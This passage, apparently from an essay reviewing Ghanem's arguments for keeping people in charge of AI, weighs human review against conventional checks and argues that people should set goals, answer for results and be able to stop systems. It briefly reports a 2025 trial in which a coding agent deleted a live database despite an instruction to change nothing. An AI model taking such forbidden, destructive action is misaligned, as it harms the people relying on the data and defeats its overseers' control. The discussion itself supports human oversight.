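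But a proof, like the conventional tools described earlier, can't show that the specification itself allows the wrong thing. It may also rest on other assumptions. For example, seL4, the core of an operating system, has a proof that it meets its specification, but its developers state that the proof depends on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

A person isn't always the best second safety layer. For checking arithmetic, finding memory errors in code or enforcing a dose limit, a conventional tool is usually cheaper and more independent. People are more useful for catching errors that nobody has managed to write a rule for, but it's also hardest to measure how many of those errors they miss.

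### Authority for reasons other than catching errors

Three reasons for keeping people in charge would remain even if they never caught a single mistake.

Somebody has to decide what the AI is for. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to schedule operations. The AI could put the sickest patients first or those who have waited longest, and no test can show which is correct until someone chooses. Ghanem argues that the people the system serves are entitled to make this choice, even though they may choose badly.

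He supports this partly with the coding experiment, where programs often failed together on hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the biggest shared fault was a plain mistake in geometry that better testing could have exposed. The argument about entitlement doesn't depend on this evidence.

People also have to answer for the results. Ghanem describes a trial in 2025 in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. The chief executive of the company that supplied the agent publicly called the deletion unacceptable, and the company then separated test data from live data and made changes easier to undo. Current law and governance rules place responsibility on people and organisations, though Ghanem accepts that a country could decide otherwise. This arrangement is fair only if the responsible person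 has real control. A clerk who has ten seconds per case does not, so holding the clerk responsible gives the company someone to blame without making anyone safer.

Finally, someone outside the system should be able to stop it, because an attacker who corrupts a model may also corrupt every check that relies on that model. An automatic cut-off can stop the system, but people have to set its limits and decide whether to trust it.

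Dependence can weaken these reasons as well. Managers who approve an AI-drafted scheduling policy without reading it haven't really decided anything. A person with a stop button may not notice when they need to press it if all their information comes from the AI. The hospital could settle its priorities before asking the AI for a draft, and collect complaints and patient outcomes without going through the AI.

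None of the three requires a person to approve every action. When an AI's actions are easy to reverse or a reliable independent check exists, Ghanem would let it act within limits that people set beforehand. People would approve serious or irreversible actions individually when there is time for a proper review, and they would always decide on changes to the goals or the limits.

### Which versions of the argument survive?

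"Keep humans in charge" can mean several things, and they need different support:

| Claim | What it needs |
| --- | --- |
| People will catch nearly all of the AI's errors | A low miss rate on the AI's own errors, measured under normal working conditions |
| Human review makes AI advice safer | Evidence that less harm gets through than without review, and that other precautions stay in place |
| AI can catch people's errors | An AI analysis saved before the AI sees the person's answer, and someone else to look at serious warnings that the person dismisses |
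| People should set the goals, answer for the results and be able to stop the system | Enough time, information and power to do so, with some of the information coming from outside the AI |

Most safety arguments rely on the first claim, which has the least support. The second is often true, but the extent depends on the task and on how the review works. The third is promising for lapses of attention, though the Kenyan trial shows how much of the benefit can be lost when sound warnings don't change decisions.

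The fourth holds even if human and AI errors overlap completely, but it provides no error rate. A hospital can have excellent reasons to leave treatment decisions to doctors and patients and still have to assume that they will miss much of the AI's bad advice. If too many dangerous doses would get through, the hospital needs a safeguard that works even when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, such as an infusion pump with a fixed maximum dose.
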